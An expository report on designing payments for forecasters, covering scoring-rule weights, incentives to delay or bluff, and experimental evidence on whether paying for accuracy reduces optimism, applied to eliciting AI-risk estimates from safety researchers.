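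The direction in which the weights move determines whether the scheme is safe. Suppose Ana is alone in the market and reports twice. The opening forecast is p0, her reports are r1 and r2, and their weights are w1 and w2. Write S(r) for the score that a forecast r earns after resolution. Her total payment is

w1[S(r1) − S(p0)] + w2[S(r2) − S(r1)]
= (w1 − w2)S(r1) + w2S(r2) − w1S(p0).

Ana can't change p0, and her second report is her last, so she does best to make it honestly. Her best first report depends on the sign of w1 − w2. If the weights fall, w1 − w2 is positive, so her first report earns a positive multiple of a proper score and she does best to report her true belief both times. If the weights are equal, the first report's score cancels out and doesn't affect her pay. If the weights rise, she earns more the worse her first report scores, so she does best to mislead the market first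 and correct it later.

With an opening forecast of 5%, b at $10,000 and a belief of 15% throughout, Ana's expected payments are roughly as follows.

| Ana's strategy | Weights 1, then 0.5 | Weights 1, then 1 | Weights 1, then 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 15% at once | $700 | $700 | $700 |
| Wait, then report 15% | $350 | $700 | $1,400 |
| Report 1%, then 15% | −$680 | $700 | $3,500 |

Under rising weights, she could make even more by starting at 0.1%, and the company's loss would no longer have a limit. Falling weights keep the limit, because the company can't lose more than w1 times what it could lose in the unweighted market. So if the same people can trade twice, a sponsor shouldn't raise the stakes as a release approaches, even to get people's attention.

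The proof assumes that nobody else trades between a forecaster's two reports. When others do, falling weights reduce the gain from bluffing (trading against one's own information to mislead others) but don't always remove it. In *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, Ban (2018) proposes a different formula, under which each forecast keeps the weight that applied when it was made. If Ben replaces Ana's forecast, he receives w2S(new) − w1S(old), whereas Chen and colleagues' formula would pay him w2[S(new) − S(old)].

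This helps because Ana earns, over her two reports, whatever Ben doesn't. A better first forecast from her leaves less for him, and its large early weight magnifies the difference. Ban proves that, under fairly mild conditions, steep enough weights make it best for her to report honestly and promptly if others are honest too. The exception is when their information is perfectly correlated, so that one person's evidence and the outcome would together reveal the other person's evidence. As an odd side effect, when the formula uses scores that are never positive, such as the log score, people expect a small payment for repeating the current forecast.

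Ban advises lowering the weight with each new forecast rather than each day, so it falls fastest when news reaches everyone at once and the temptation to mislead is greatest. This isn't enough for a company that needs warning before a release. In a quiet market the weight would hardly move, and a lone researcher with bad news would again have no reason to report it before the deadline.

### When it pays to wait

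Even in a market that rewards being first, a forecaster can sometimes earn more by letting others forecast first. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) gives an example that applies well to AI risk because it involves a rare event, with an opening forecast of 2%. Each forecaster has one piece of evidence, which points the right way 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

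Suppose the evidence comes from safety tests, each of which gives an alarm 80% of the time if an incident is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't. Each alarm then multiplies the odds of an incident by four. The first alarm raises the forecast from 2% to about 7.5%, and three more raise it to 25%, 57% and 84%. But most tests of a safe model give no alarm, so a forecaster's expected earnings are an average over all possible test results.

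| Order of report | Forecast if every test so far gave an alarm | Average gain with the quadratic score | Average gain with the log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 0.0017 | 0.0162b |
| 2 | 25% | 0.0041 | 0.0153b |
| 3 | 57% | 0.0062 | 0.0134b |
| 4 | 84% | 0.0051 | 0.0109b |

The two scores use different units, so amounts are comparable only within a column. Under the quadratic score, the third researcher to report earns almost four times as much on average as the first. This score depends on how many percentage points the forecast moves, and the first alarm moves it by less than six points while the third moves it by more than thirty. Schoenebeck and colleagues note that a forecaster who expects to be first will therefore wait. If several researchers reason this way, the market can stay at 2% even though each of them has an alarming result.

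The log score removes the problem. It depends on ratios, so a move from 2% to 7.5% counts as large, and the average gain is highest for whoever reports first. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that with the log score, forecasters do best to report honestly at their first opportunity whenever their evidence is independent given the outcome. Evidence is independent in this sense if, once you know whether the incident will happen, one person's test result gives you no further information about another's.

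*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) derives the same result from information theory. The average payment under the log score is b times the mutual information between the evidence and the outcome, which measures how much each reduces uncertainty about the other. Write H for uncertainty, A and B for Ana's and Ben's test results, and Y for the outcome. If Ana reports first, her evidence is worth

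H(A) − H(A|Y),

which is the uncertainty about her result before and after one learns the outcome. If Ben has already reported, it is worth

H(A|B) − H(A|Y).

The last term is the same in both lines because, once the outcome is known, Ben's result doesn't help predict Ana's. But H(A|B) can't be larger than H(A), since learning Ben's result can't on average make Ana's harder to guess. Ana's evidence is therefore worth at least as much if she goes first as if she goes second.

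### Substitutes and complements

Ana's and Ben's tests are substitutes, meaning each is worth less once the other has been published. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives the example of a commuter who wants to know whether it will rain. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, while the temperature and the dew point are complements, because neither helps much alone in predicting rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

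Chen and Waggoner prove that if forecasters' information consists of substitutes in a strict sense, they rush to reveal it in every equilibrium of the market. If it consists of complements, they delay as long as possible. Whether two pieces of information are substitutes depends partly on the scoring rule, so forecasters with the same tests can rush under the log score and wait under the quadratic score. But changing the rule can't always prevent delay. Chen and Waggoner looked for a general way to design a rule that would make any given information substitutes, and their results were mostly negative.

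Many pieces of information about AI risk could be complements. Suppose an incident will happen only if a model has a dangerous capability and its safeguards are weak. Each condition has a 20% chance of being true, independently of the other, so the opening forecast is 4%. Ana knows whether the model has the capability, and Ben knows whether the safeguards are weak. With the log score and b at $10,000, whoever reports first earns about $680 on average, and whoever reports second earns about $1,000. Both would therefore rather wait, even though the company uses the better scoring rule.

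The company could instead ask separate questions about the capability and the safeguards. Ben's knowledge doesn't help predict whether the model has the capability, so Ana gains nothing by waiting for him. Each question would need an outcome that somebody can check. Each answer would also be worth about $5,000 at the same b, so the company would probably want to lower the stakes.

Researchers who test the same model with similar methods probably hold substitutes, while specialists who each understand a different link in a chain of failures are more likely to hold complements. The theory assumes that people know the structure of each other's evidence and work out the best time to speak. Few researchers are likely to do this exactly, but Ana can see without much calculation that her result will be worth more after the safeguards team has reported.

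### Paying for what each forecast adds

Schoenebeck and colleagues designed a market meant to make forecasters report promptly without starting a race. They call it the Marginal Value Prediction market. It pays each forecaster for the difference that the report makes to the group's forecast, over all the time during which that forecast is useful. Forecaster i receives

∫ h(t)[S(p(t), y) − S(p₋ᵢ(t), y)] dt.

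Here p(t) is the group's forecast at time t, and p₋ᵢ(t) is what it would have been without i's report. The function h(t) describes how useful a good forecast is to the sponsor at time t. If the company might have to decide at any time, h(t) could fall steadily. For a single decision on a known date, Schoenebeck and colleagues propose a simpler version that pays everyone as if they had reported last, so no one gains by reporting a day before someone else.

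In the earlier example, the market opens at 2% and uses the log score. Suppose Ana reports an alarm at once, Ben reports another ten days later, and the incident eventually happens. For the first ten days, Ana receives a credit of 1.33 per unit of weight for raising the forecast from 2% to 7.5%. After that, the group's forecast is 25%, but it would have been 7.5% without her, so her credit falls to 1.18. If she had waited ten days to report, she would have lost all the credit for those first ten days.

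Now suppose that Ana and Ben find the same fact, and Ana reports it first. Once Ben reports it too, the forecast no longer depends on Ana, and she stops earning credit. She receives ten days' pay if her lead was ten days, and one second's pay if it was one second. An ordinary market scoring rule would give her the whole reward in either case.

Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this market has an equilibrium in which everyone reports honestly and as soon as they have evidence, and puts in the amount of effort that is best for the forecasters and the sponsor together. The sponsor doesn't have to know how reliable the evidence is or how hard it is to get.

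The assumptions are demanding. Everyone's evidence must be equally reliable and independent given the outcome, the forecasters must know how reliable it is, and each must report only once. To calculate what the forecast would have been without Ana, the sponsor must separate her evidence from everyone else's, so it asks her how much more likely her evidence would be if an incident were coming than if one were not, rather than asking for her overall estimate of the risk. Ban doubts that experts can answer this, because they often don't know which part of their belief comes from private information. For example, two safety researchers who have read the same paper may each count it as their own evidence.

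The payments can also exceed the value of what the sponsor learns. With the quadratic score in the 2% example, two reports together improve the forecast by 0.0058 on average. Each forecaster receives credit for the difference between having one report and having two, which is 0.0041, so the credits total 0.0082. With the log score, the credits add up to slightly less than the improvement. A sponsor who wants to try this market for rare risks should therefore use the log score.

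### When an expert speaks

So far, each forecaster has had a single piece of evidence. A safety researcher usually learns something new every few weeks, and the public keeps learning too. In *When should an expert make a prediction?*, Azar, Ban and Mansour (2016) study an expert who learns over time alongside the public but may make only one forecast. The expert forecasts a number, such as a price or a benchmark score. The public estimate moves randomly toward the true value as the date approaches, and the expert's private estimate is always more accurate on average. The expert's reward is the improvement in the log score.

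If t periods remain, the public estimate is x and the expert's is y, the expert can expect to earn

(y − x)²/(2t)

plus an amount that depends only on how good the expert is. An expert who happens to agree with the public therefore has little to gain by speaking today. Tomorrow the two estimates may have drifted apart. The best strategy is to wait until the gap passes a threshold, and Azar and colleagues find that better experts should hold out for a larger gap. A sponsor who allows only one forecast per person would hear last from the people it most wants to hear from.

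*The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (Ban, Azar and Mansour, 2017) shows that the same expert, if allowed to revise, does best to report honestly whenever a new signal arrives, because making a forecast today no longer rules out making one tomorrow. When many periods remain, the total expected reward grows with the logarithm of their number. An expert who starts 10,000 periods ahead can therefore expect roughly twice as much as one who starts 100 periods ahead, so the market pays more for an earlier start, but not in proportion to the extra time.

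Ban and colleagues also give an example in which an expert who can revise should still keep quiet at first. Every signal is off by the same unknown amount and is equally likely to be too high or too low, so anyone who sees one of each can average them to get the exact answer. The expert receives a signal on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, and the expert receives another on Tuesday. If the expert publishes on Sunday, the public has a 50% chance of working out the answer on Monday. If the expert waits, there is a 75% chance that the three signals will include both a high one and a low one, in which case only the expert will know the answer on Tuesday.

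These signals are complements, and researchers who each hold half of a puzzle are similarly tempted to wait. When signals are not complements, a market should let people revise their forecasts as often as they like. A survey that accepts only one number from each researcher, at any time in the next six months, gives the best informed a reason to wait.

### The cost of rewarding speed

A reward for being first can make people spend money to win by a margin that benefits nobody else. Schoenebeck and colleagues describe "courtsiders", who attend tennis matches to send results to gamblers a few seconds ahead of the broadcast. The US Open once ejected 20 of them. In finance, a $300 million cable between New York and Chicago cut a signal's round-trip time from 14.5 to 13.1 milliseconds, although prices would have adjusted moments later anyway.

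Their model shows that a race to report first can wipe out the gain from producing information. Suppose a fact about an AI model is worth $30,000 to the company, and any researcher can establish it with $10,000 of work. If one researcher does the work, the company and the researcher are together $20,000 better off. But if the market pays $30,000 to whoever reports first, three researchers will each spend $10,000 for a one-in-three chance of winning. Together they spend $30,000 to produce information worth $30,000, so the $20,000 gain is lost. In this version of the model, adding more researchers doesn't help, because their total spending still equals the value of the information. The waste is worst when information is easy to get and highly accurate, since many people can then find the same thing quickly.

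Races also discourage slow work. Suppose a company's opening forecast is 5% and a researcher has time for either a quick test that is right 80% of the time or a long evaluation that is right 95% of the time. With the log score and b at $10,000, the quick test earns about $390 on average and the long evaluation about $1,150. If the payment weight falls by more than two-thirds during the long evaluation, the quick test pays better, although it is much less informative. Even without weights, the researcher may choose the quick test for fear that a colleague will forecast first.

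The weight should therefore fall only as fast as the forecast becomes less useful to the sponsor. If the company will decide on June 1 and couldn't act sooner, a forecast on May 1 is no more useful than one on May 20, so a weight that falls during May only encourages haste. If engineers need three weeks to repair a safeguard, the weight should drop sharply three weeks before the release. The company can also treat all forecasts that arrive in the same week as simultaneous, much as some economists have proposed that stock exchanges collect orders and execute them in batches. Researchers would then have no reason to rush to submit minutes before one another, and could take a few more days to check a result.

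## Does paying for accuracy make people less optimistic?

These payment rules rely on people forecasting differently when they are paid for accuracy. The best evidence on this comes from owners of small American businesses. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) found that rewards for accuracy removed most of the owners' average optimism but made their forecasts only slightly more accurate.

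### A trial with business owners

The three economists worked with a payments company that serves over a million US businesses, so they could check every forecast against real revenue. Between 2019 and 2024 they surveyed 6,594 businesses in ten waves and collected 18,060 forecasts of how much each business would take in through the payments company over the next three months. The median business had two employees, and nearly everyone who answered was the founder or chief executive of their business.

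On average, the forecasts exceeded actual revenue by 16% of the midpoint between the two. Only 18% of them came within 10% of actual revenue. In one wave of the survey, owners put their chance of coming that close at 63% on average.

In the first four waves, any owner whose forecast came within 10% of actual revenue received a $25 gift card. In the fifth, seventh and ninth waves, Bloom and colleagues randomly assigned a quarter of the owners no prize, another quarter a $25 prize, and the rest a prize of between $50 and $400. The table gives the estimated effect of raising the prize from zero to $400, based on 6,260 forecasts. The confidence intervals follow from the published standard errors and assume each extra $100 has the same effect.

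| Outcome | Average without a prize | Change with a $400 prize | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error | 10.9% too high | −7.6 points | −13.1 to −2.1 |
| Forecasts within 10% of actual revenue | 16.1% | +3.6 points | +0.5 to +6.7 |
| Mean squared error | 0.610 | −0.036 | −0.114 to +0.042 |

The $400 prize therefore removed about 70% of the average optimism (Bloom and colleagues say around three quarters), though the true figure could be anywhere from a fifth to all of it. The starting point is 10.9% rather than 16% because owners happened to be less optimistic in the waves when the trial ran.

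Small prizes seem to have removed much of the optimism. A prize of $25 to $50 cut average optimism by more than half, and almost none remained above $200. But every owner in the first wave stood to win $25, and their forecasts were still 35% too high on average.

The forecasts became only slightly more accurate because the owners differed widely. Among the 457 businesses that answered at least eight times, each business's average error ranged from 37% too low at the tenth percentile to 51% too high at the ninetieth. Prizes lowered forecasts by a similar amount across this range, which made the optimists more accurate and the pessimists less accurate. Without a prize, average optimism accounted for only about 2% of the mean squared error (0.109² is about 0.012, out of 0.610), so removing it entirely would hardly have improved the typical forecast.

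A company that averages the estimates of many researchers might gain more than this suggests. Averaging removes much of their individual error but not the optimism they share, so a payment that reduces that optimism could improve the average considerably.

Prizes didn't make owners less overconfident. Each owner also gave a lowest and a highest plausible figure, and without a prize the outcome fell outside that range 36% of the time. Larger prizes didn't measurably change that rate, although the prizes didn't depend on the ranges.

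### How long the effect lasted

Owners offered a larger prize in one wave were not measurably less optimistic in the next. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the effect was temporary, but their data don't rule out a lasting effect as large as the original 7.6 points. The estimated effect of a $400 prize on the next wave's average error is a drop of 2 points, with an interval from a drop of 9.8 to a rise of 5.8. The evidence that the gain in accuracy faded is stronger, because the interval for the share of forecasts within 10% rules out a lasting gain as large as the original 3.6 points.

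Bloom and colleagues also tested a cheaper remedy in the trial. They asked a random half of the owners to look up their last three months' revenue on their account dashboard before forecasting, which added about 45 seconds to the survey. This reduced average optimism from 11.0% to 7.3%, cut the mean squared error by 14%, and raised the share of forecasts within 10% by 2 points, about as much as an extra $220 in prize money would have. Unlike the prizes, it raised forecasts that were too low as well as lowering those that were too high.

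The dashboard was free and always available, yet owners who had used it once were no more accurate in the next wave. They may have thought they already knew what it would show. Two other remedies, a set of up to ten practice forecasts and a prompt to consider the best and worst cases first, had no measurable effect on accuracy.

An AI company could copy the dashboard by showing its researchers how often past models caused incidents, and how their own past forecasts turned out, before asking for a new estimate. This would be most useful for frequent events such as security incidents, because there is no comparable record for catastrophes.

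### A prize for coming close

The prize in this trial was not a proper scoring rule, which makes the drop in optimism harder to interpret. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 60% chance of taking in $100,000 and a 40% chance of taking in $150,000. The average, weighted by these chances, is $120,000, but a forecast of $120,000 would be more than 10% off in both cases and couldn't win. A forecast of about $100,000 has the best chance of winning, at 60%.

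A prize for coming close therefore rewards reporting the most likely figure, or mode, rather than the mean. If owners believe they have a small chance of a very good quarter, their mode is lower than their mean. A larger prize then gives them more reason to report the lower number, so their forecasts will look less optimistic even if their beliefs haven't changed. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the prize elicits something close to the mode, but reply that the mode, median and mean are nearly the same for most of these businesses, judging by the ranges and probabilities that owners gave. The problem is therefore probably limited, but it could still account for part of the drop.

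If researchers won a prize for correctly answering a yes-or-no question about a rare harm, everyone who thought the risk was below 50% would answer no. The prize would therefore be as useless as paying in proportion to the stated probability.

### Forecasters who want one outcome

Business owners may be optimistic on purpose. *Is Optimism Real?* (Simmons and Massey, 2012) points out that people who can influence an outcome may state a hopeful forecast as a goal, to motivate themselves. A safety researcher who predicts that an evaluation will be ready by March may be doing the same. To remove this motive, Simmons and Massey studied American football fans, who care intensely about results they can't affect.

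In one study, 770 fans picked the winner of a single game in the 2010 season. About half predicted a game that involved their favorite team, and the others predicted a game between two teams they had no strong feelings about. Each fan was randomly assigned a prize of $5 or $50 for a correct pick. Among fans predicting their favorite team's game, 81.0% picked that team to win when the prize was $5, compared with 75.7% when it was $50.

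If all these fans had followed the Las Vegas odds, 54.5% would have picked their own team, because that was the share whose team was the favorite. The excess over that share therefore fell from about 26 percentage points to 21, or by roughly a fifth. Even this fall could be due to chance, because with about 200 fans in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise.

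Most of the optimism also seems to have been sincere. Simmons and Massey picked out the 313 participants who gave their chosen team more than a 50% chance, expected to be more surprised by a loss than by a win, rated their motivation to be accurate at the maximum, and said they truly believed their prediction. Fans in this group still favored their own teams, though somewhat less than in the whole sample.

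Practice doesn't seem to remove this kind of optimism either. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) asked fans for predictions every week of the 2008 season, paid them for accuracy and gave them extensive feedback. The fans were still too optimistic about their favorite teams at the end of the season.

An employee with shares in an AI company has a financial interest in the outcome as well as hopes for it. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, created a small version of this situation with 145 Oxford students. They looked at charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price between £4,000 and £16,000. "Farmers" earned more if the price turned out high and "bakers" earned more if it turned out low, with up to £12 of real money at stake. Everyone also received a bonus for accuracy, calculated using a form of the log score.

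Farmers predicted prices £452 higher on average than bakers did, although both saw the same charts. The gap did not shrink as the bonus grew: it was £298 when the maximum bonus was £1, £569 at £2 and £645 at £5. The differences between these gaps could be chance, and the groups were too small to rule out a modest decline. But Mayraz could reject a theory in which people weigh the pleasure of a hopeful belief against the bonus money it costs them, and in which a bonus five times as large would cut the bias to a fifth.

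The gap was more than twice as large on the charts that students found hardest to predict. That is a bad sign for forecasts of AI risk, where almost everything is hard to predict. However, *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later attempt to replicate the experiment found a tendency toward pessimism instead.

### When effort improves the evidence

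Engelmann and colleagues suspected that the earlier results were mixed because most laboratory studies offered people something to gain, whereas wishful thinking might be mainly a way to cope with fear. In their experiments, participants said which of two kinds of pattern they had just seen. One kind carried a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money. The answer did not affect the shock or loss, so participants had every reason to be accurate. The researchers measured wishful thinking by how much worse participants were at recognizing the threatening pattern than the harmless one.

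In each experiment, a correct answer earned a much larger bonus in some rounds than in others. The table shows the gap in accuracy between harmless and threatening patterns, and how much the larger bonus changed it.

| Task and threat | Participants | Bonus for accuracy | Gap in accuracy | Change in gap with larger bonus (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tilted pattern, electric shock | 60 | €1 or €20 | 4.1 points | −0.9 (−4.4 to +2.6) |
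| One tilted pattern, loss of money | 221 | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 points | −1.0 (−4.5 to +2.5) |
| Eight tilted patterns in a row, loss of money | 426 | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 points | +0.1 (−1.6 to +1.8) |
| Red and blue dots, loss of money | 407 | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 points | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.2) |

The third experiment is the most informative because its interval is narrow. A bonus 200 times larger probably removed less than half of a 4.3-point gap, and perhaps none of it. Participants took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder when the bonus was large, but in the first three experiments the patterns flashed by too quickly for effort to help much.

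In the dot experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, so they could count if they wanted to. The larger bonus raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points. It also reduced wishful thinking among people who said they sometimes counted, but not among those who never did. Participants chose whether to count, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomized ones. But it fits the finding, in all four experiments, that wishful thinking was stronger when the pattern was harder to make out. Money may reduce wishful thinking mainly by motivating people to gather better evidence.

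In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues kept the possible earnings the same but described them either as losses from a starting sum or as winnings. People who faced losses were 14 points worse at recognizing the bad news, while those who stood to win were about 5 points too pessimistic. AI safety researchers are asked mostly about harms, so experiments with prizes may understate their optimism.

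All these sums are small next to a salary or a block of shares. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether very large payments work better. They gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi tasks known to produce errors, and raised the payment a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. With the larger payment, the students spent 40% longer on their answers but did only slightly better or no better.

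Enke and colleagues studied four errors: ignoring how common something is to begin with, sticking too close to an arbitrary starting number, failing to think through what would follow in each possible case, and trusting a wrong first intuition. The largest improvements came from relying less on intuition. None of these errors is wishful thinking, but each could also distort a risk estimate. For example, a researcher who has just read an alarming test result may forget how rarely such results lead to incidents, and a large payment won't necessarily help them remember.

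### Paying for sincere answers

Political surveys are a more direct way to separate what people believe from what they say. Democrats and Republicans in the US tend to give answers that flatter their own party when asked whether unemployment or inflation rose under a particular president. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, paid some respondents small amounts for correct answers, which reduced the gap between the parties' answers by more than half. When they also paid a smaller sum for answering "don't know", the gap fell by about 80%.

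Offering survey respondents a few cents for the right answer doesn't teach them what inflation was in the 1980s. Much of the partisan gap was therefore reporting bias. The effect of paying for "don't know" suggests that many other respondents had no real belief and had been giving their party's line. A safety researcher who has never thought hard about biological attacks could similarly repeat the figure that colleagues usually give.

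A limit of this method is that respondents may give the answer they expect to be paid for, even if they don't believe it. This is less of a problem for forecasts that an outside event will settle, because the payment doesn't depend on the sponsor's opinion.

By this standard, some of the business owners' optimism also looks like reporting bias. Small prizes had a large effect, and owners who spent twice as long on the question because of a large prize became less hopeful but not much better informed. Bloom and colleagues favor a slightly different explanation, that owners find optimism useful for motivating themselves, their employees and their investors, but can briefly put it aside when a forecast has consequences. The two explanations are hard to distinguish in this trial, and either would account for an effect that disappears once the prize is gone.

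### A truthful rule that distorts answers

A payment rule can also lead people to report something other than what they believe, even if honesty would earn them the most. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) demonstrated this with a version of the quadratic score that many economists regarded as the best available. Under this version, a better score raises the chance of winning a fixed prize rather than the amount paid. In theory, this makes honesty the best policy even for people who dislike risk.

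The experiment gave participants the true probabilities, so any other answer was an error. When participants saw full details of how their answers affected their chances, more than 40% of their reports were false, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports tended to be too close to 50%. Participants reported most accurately when the researchers withheld the details of the payment.

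For example, someone who believes a risk is 15% and reports 15% has a 97.75% chance of the prize if there is no incident and a 27.75% chance if there is one. Reporting 30% changes these to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance of winning from 87.25% to 85%, because an incident is unlikely. But the higher report can look better to someone who overlooks that, since it adds 23 points if there is an incident and loses less than 7 if there isn't.

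If payment pulls answers toward 50%, a researcher who thinks a rare harm has a 5% chance of happening might report 10%. A sponsor who wants to reduce optimism would then wrongly think the payment had made the researcher more realistic. The sponsor could catch this mistake by also asking about unlikely good outcomes, because a pull toward 50% would raise those forecasts too.

Safety researchers are probably more comfortable with probabilities than the average volunteer, but nobody seems to have checked whether they make this error. The safest course is to tell them plainly that they'll earn the most by reporting what they believe, and to give the formula only to those who ask.

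### Paying for forecasts about science

Forecasting projects closer to AI research have often paid for taking part, which is easier than paying for accuracy. SciCast was a market on science and technology questions. When it started in January 2014, Hanson said that it couldn't pay participants, and many people involved doubted that money would help anyway. That spring it ran a four-week test, which Hanson announced on his blog in Overcoming Bias' *SciCast Pays Out Big!*

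SciCast participants could win a profile badge on Wednesdays, a $25 gift card on Fridays, and both on Tuesdays. On each prize day, SciCast randomly chose 60 valid forecasts and comments to win. It averaged fewer than 60 a day, so nearly every contribution would win unless activity rose. By comparing the days, SciCast could learn whether money or recognition attracted more forecasts. But careless forecasts were as likely to win as careful ones, so the test provides no evidence on whether paying for accuracy reduces optimism.

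The Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers predict the results of studies before they are published, also paid for quantity. Under its *Forecaster Incentives* (2022), forecasters earned $100 for every ten surveys they completed, up to $500, with another $500 for each of the 20 people who completed the most in a year. This gave forecasters a reason to finish surveys quickly, although the platform could disqualify people who didn't take them seriously. The program ended in September 2023.

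The business trial was one of the studies on the platform, and the predictions for it were too optimistic. The 53 people who completed the survey, mostly economists, expected practice forecasts to raise the owners' success rate by 10.9 points and the prompt about best and worst cases to raise it by 9.3. Neither had a measurable effect. Their prediction for the $400 prize was closer. They expected a gain of 5.7 points, and the actual gain was about 3.5. Bloom and colleagues had offered to give $100 to charity on behalf of one randomly chosen forecaster, regardless of accuracy. So researchers can be too optimistic about other people's experiments, but this case can't show whether paying for accuracy would have helped.

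### How much payment could change a risk estimate

Paying for accuracy most clearly reduces optimism that people can drop at will. It removed more than half of the partisan gap and roughly 70% of the owners' average optimism, at modest cost, but there is no good evidence that the improvement lasts once the payments stop. A company that wants candid estimates from its researchers should therefore expect to pay for every round of forecasts.

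Sincere optimism is much harder to reduce. Paying football fans ten times as much reduced it by perhaps a fifth, and possibly not at all. Paying 200 times as much made no clear difference when people had no way to get better evidence. Payment is more promising if researchers can use the extra effort to get better evidence, such as by running another test or reading the records of past incidents. A large reward for estimating the chance of catastrophe by 2100 would mostly lead researchers to think for longer about the same evidence.

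None of these experiments asked specialists for the probability of a rare harm, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. A company could measure the effect on its own researchers by paying for accuracy on a random half of its questions. If they give incidents an average chance of 5% on the unpaid questions and 9% on the paid ones, and 15% of the incidents in each group happen, payment has reduced their underestimate from 10 percentage points to 6. The company would need several hundred questions to measure this reliably, including some about unlikely good outcomes.

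## Have markets among employees and scientists removed optimism?

A prediction market could correct optimism even if most of its traders stay optimistic, because anyone who thinks a price reflects too much optimism can profit by betting against it. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, analyzed 70,706 trades that Google employees made in the company's internal markets between April 2005 and September 2007. The prices were reasonably accurate overall, but about 10 percentage points too high for outcomes that were good for Google.

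### Google's markets

Each quarter, Google opened 25 to 30 markets on questions such as how many people would use Gmail, whether a product would be ready on time, or whether an office would open in Russia. Each question had two to five possible answers. A contract on the right answer paid one "Gooble", a unit of play money, and the others paid nothing. Employees received new Goobles every quarter, and at the end of the quarter Google converted them into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. Someone with twice as many Goobles got twice as many tickets. A single prize for the top trader would have encouraged long-shot bets.

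Of the 6,425 people with accounts, 1,463 traded at least once. These traders were more likely than other employees to be programmers and to belong to the company's email lists on investing and poker, so they were fairly numerate.

Cowgill and colleagues could rank the answers from worst to best for Google in 157 of the 270 markets. The optimism was greatest in markets with two answers, where the better outcome traded at 46% on average but happened only 20% of the time. These averages give more weight to markets with more trades. Markets with five answers, which typically asked about quantities such as the number of Gmail users, showed little optimism. Their best outcome traded at 24% and happened 27% of the time.

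The subject of the question also mattered. The table compares the price of the best outcome with the price of a neutral one, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Subject | Markets | Excess price of the best outcome | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, such as deadlines and product quality | 38 | 21 points | 6 to 36 |
| Company news, such as office openings | 22 | 18 points | 6 to 31 |
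| Demand for Google's products | 51 | 4 points | −4 to 12 |
| Outside news that affected Google | 42 | −10 points | −18 to −2 |

Employees were too optimistic about things they controlled and, if anything, too pessimistic about the rest of the world. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), a later analysis of the same markets, finds clear optimism only about whether projects would finish on schedule. An AI company should therefore be most suspicious of its researchers' forecasts about their own work, such as whether a safeguard will be ready before a launch. It has less reason to expect optimism about a rival's next model.

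Google's projects might simply have gone worse than anyone could have expected. Cowgill and colleagues doubt this because the company's share price more than tripled over the period, and most of the rise came in 2005, when the optimism was greatest. But a company can prosper while missing its deadlines, so the share price doesn't rule out this explanation.

The daily movements of the share price are better evidence. On the day after a 2% rise, the excess price of good outcomes was 4.4 points larger than usual, and the effect was gone a day later. Real news about a project would have changed its prospects for longer, so the rising share price probably just put employees in a good mood. A company that asks its staff to estimate risk could reduce this problem by collecting forecasts over several weeks, and should avoid collecting them all on the day after a successful funding round.

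### Who was optimistic?

New Google employees were more likely than their colleagues to bet on good outcomes. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they may not yet have learned that the company's deadlines were goals rather than forecasts.

People who worked on a project, and their friends, also tended to bet on its success, perhaps to impress management or because they believed in their own team. They made about 10% of the trades. Programmers at Google's two largest offices, who probably knew a lot about other teams' projects, tended to bet the other way and made money. This suggests including researchers in safety forecasts who understand a technique but had no part in developing it.

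Employees also seem to have picked up opinions from whoever sat nearby. A trader was 12% to 20% more likely to bet on an outcome if a colleague ten feet away already had. People on different floors of the same building traded no more alike than people in different cities. Google moved its employees' desks about every three months, which helped Cowgill and colleagues check whether like-minded people had just been seated near each other. Employees' trades resembled those of people they had sat near three months earlier, but not those of people they would sit near three months later. Twenty researchers who share an office may therefore provide far fewer than twenty independent opinions.

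### Why traders don't fully correct an optimistic price

Some employees made money by betting against the overly optimistic prices, but a few realistic traders can move a price only a limited amount.

If people bet more when the price is further from their own estimate, the price settles near the average of their estimates, weighted by how much money each has. Suppose twelve employees with equal funds trade on whether a safeguard will be ready on time. Eight think the chance is 60%, and four correctly think it is 20%. The price will be about 47%. If two of the four don't want to bet against their colleagues' project and stay out, the price rises to 52%, and if all four stay out, it is 60%. The four would need seven-eighths of the money to bring the price down to 25%.

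In an ordinary financial market, accurate traders might eventually gain more influence over prices, because they win money from inaccurate traders and can place larger bets next time. Google prevented this by giving everyone the same new supply of Goobles each quarter. This is fairer and keeps beginners interested, but it also gives optimists a new chance to move the price. A company could let successful forecasters keep part of their winnings for the next round.

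Some traders also dislike selling, whatever the contract is about. At Google, the bids for a complete set of one market's contracts added up to more than one Gooble on 1,747 occasions, so anyone could have bought a set from Google for one Gooble and sold the contracts separately at a profit. The opposite opportunity, a complete set on sale for less than one Gooble, arose only 495 times. This reluctance to sell made the average contract about 1.5 points too expensive. It can't explain why good outcomes in particular were overpriced, because employees who doubted that a project would meet its deadline could buy the contract that paid if it was late.

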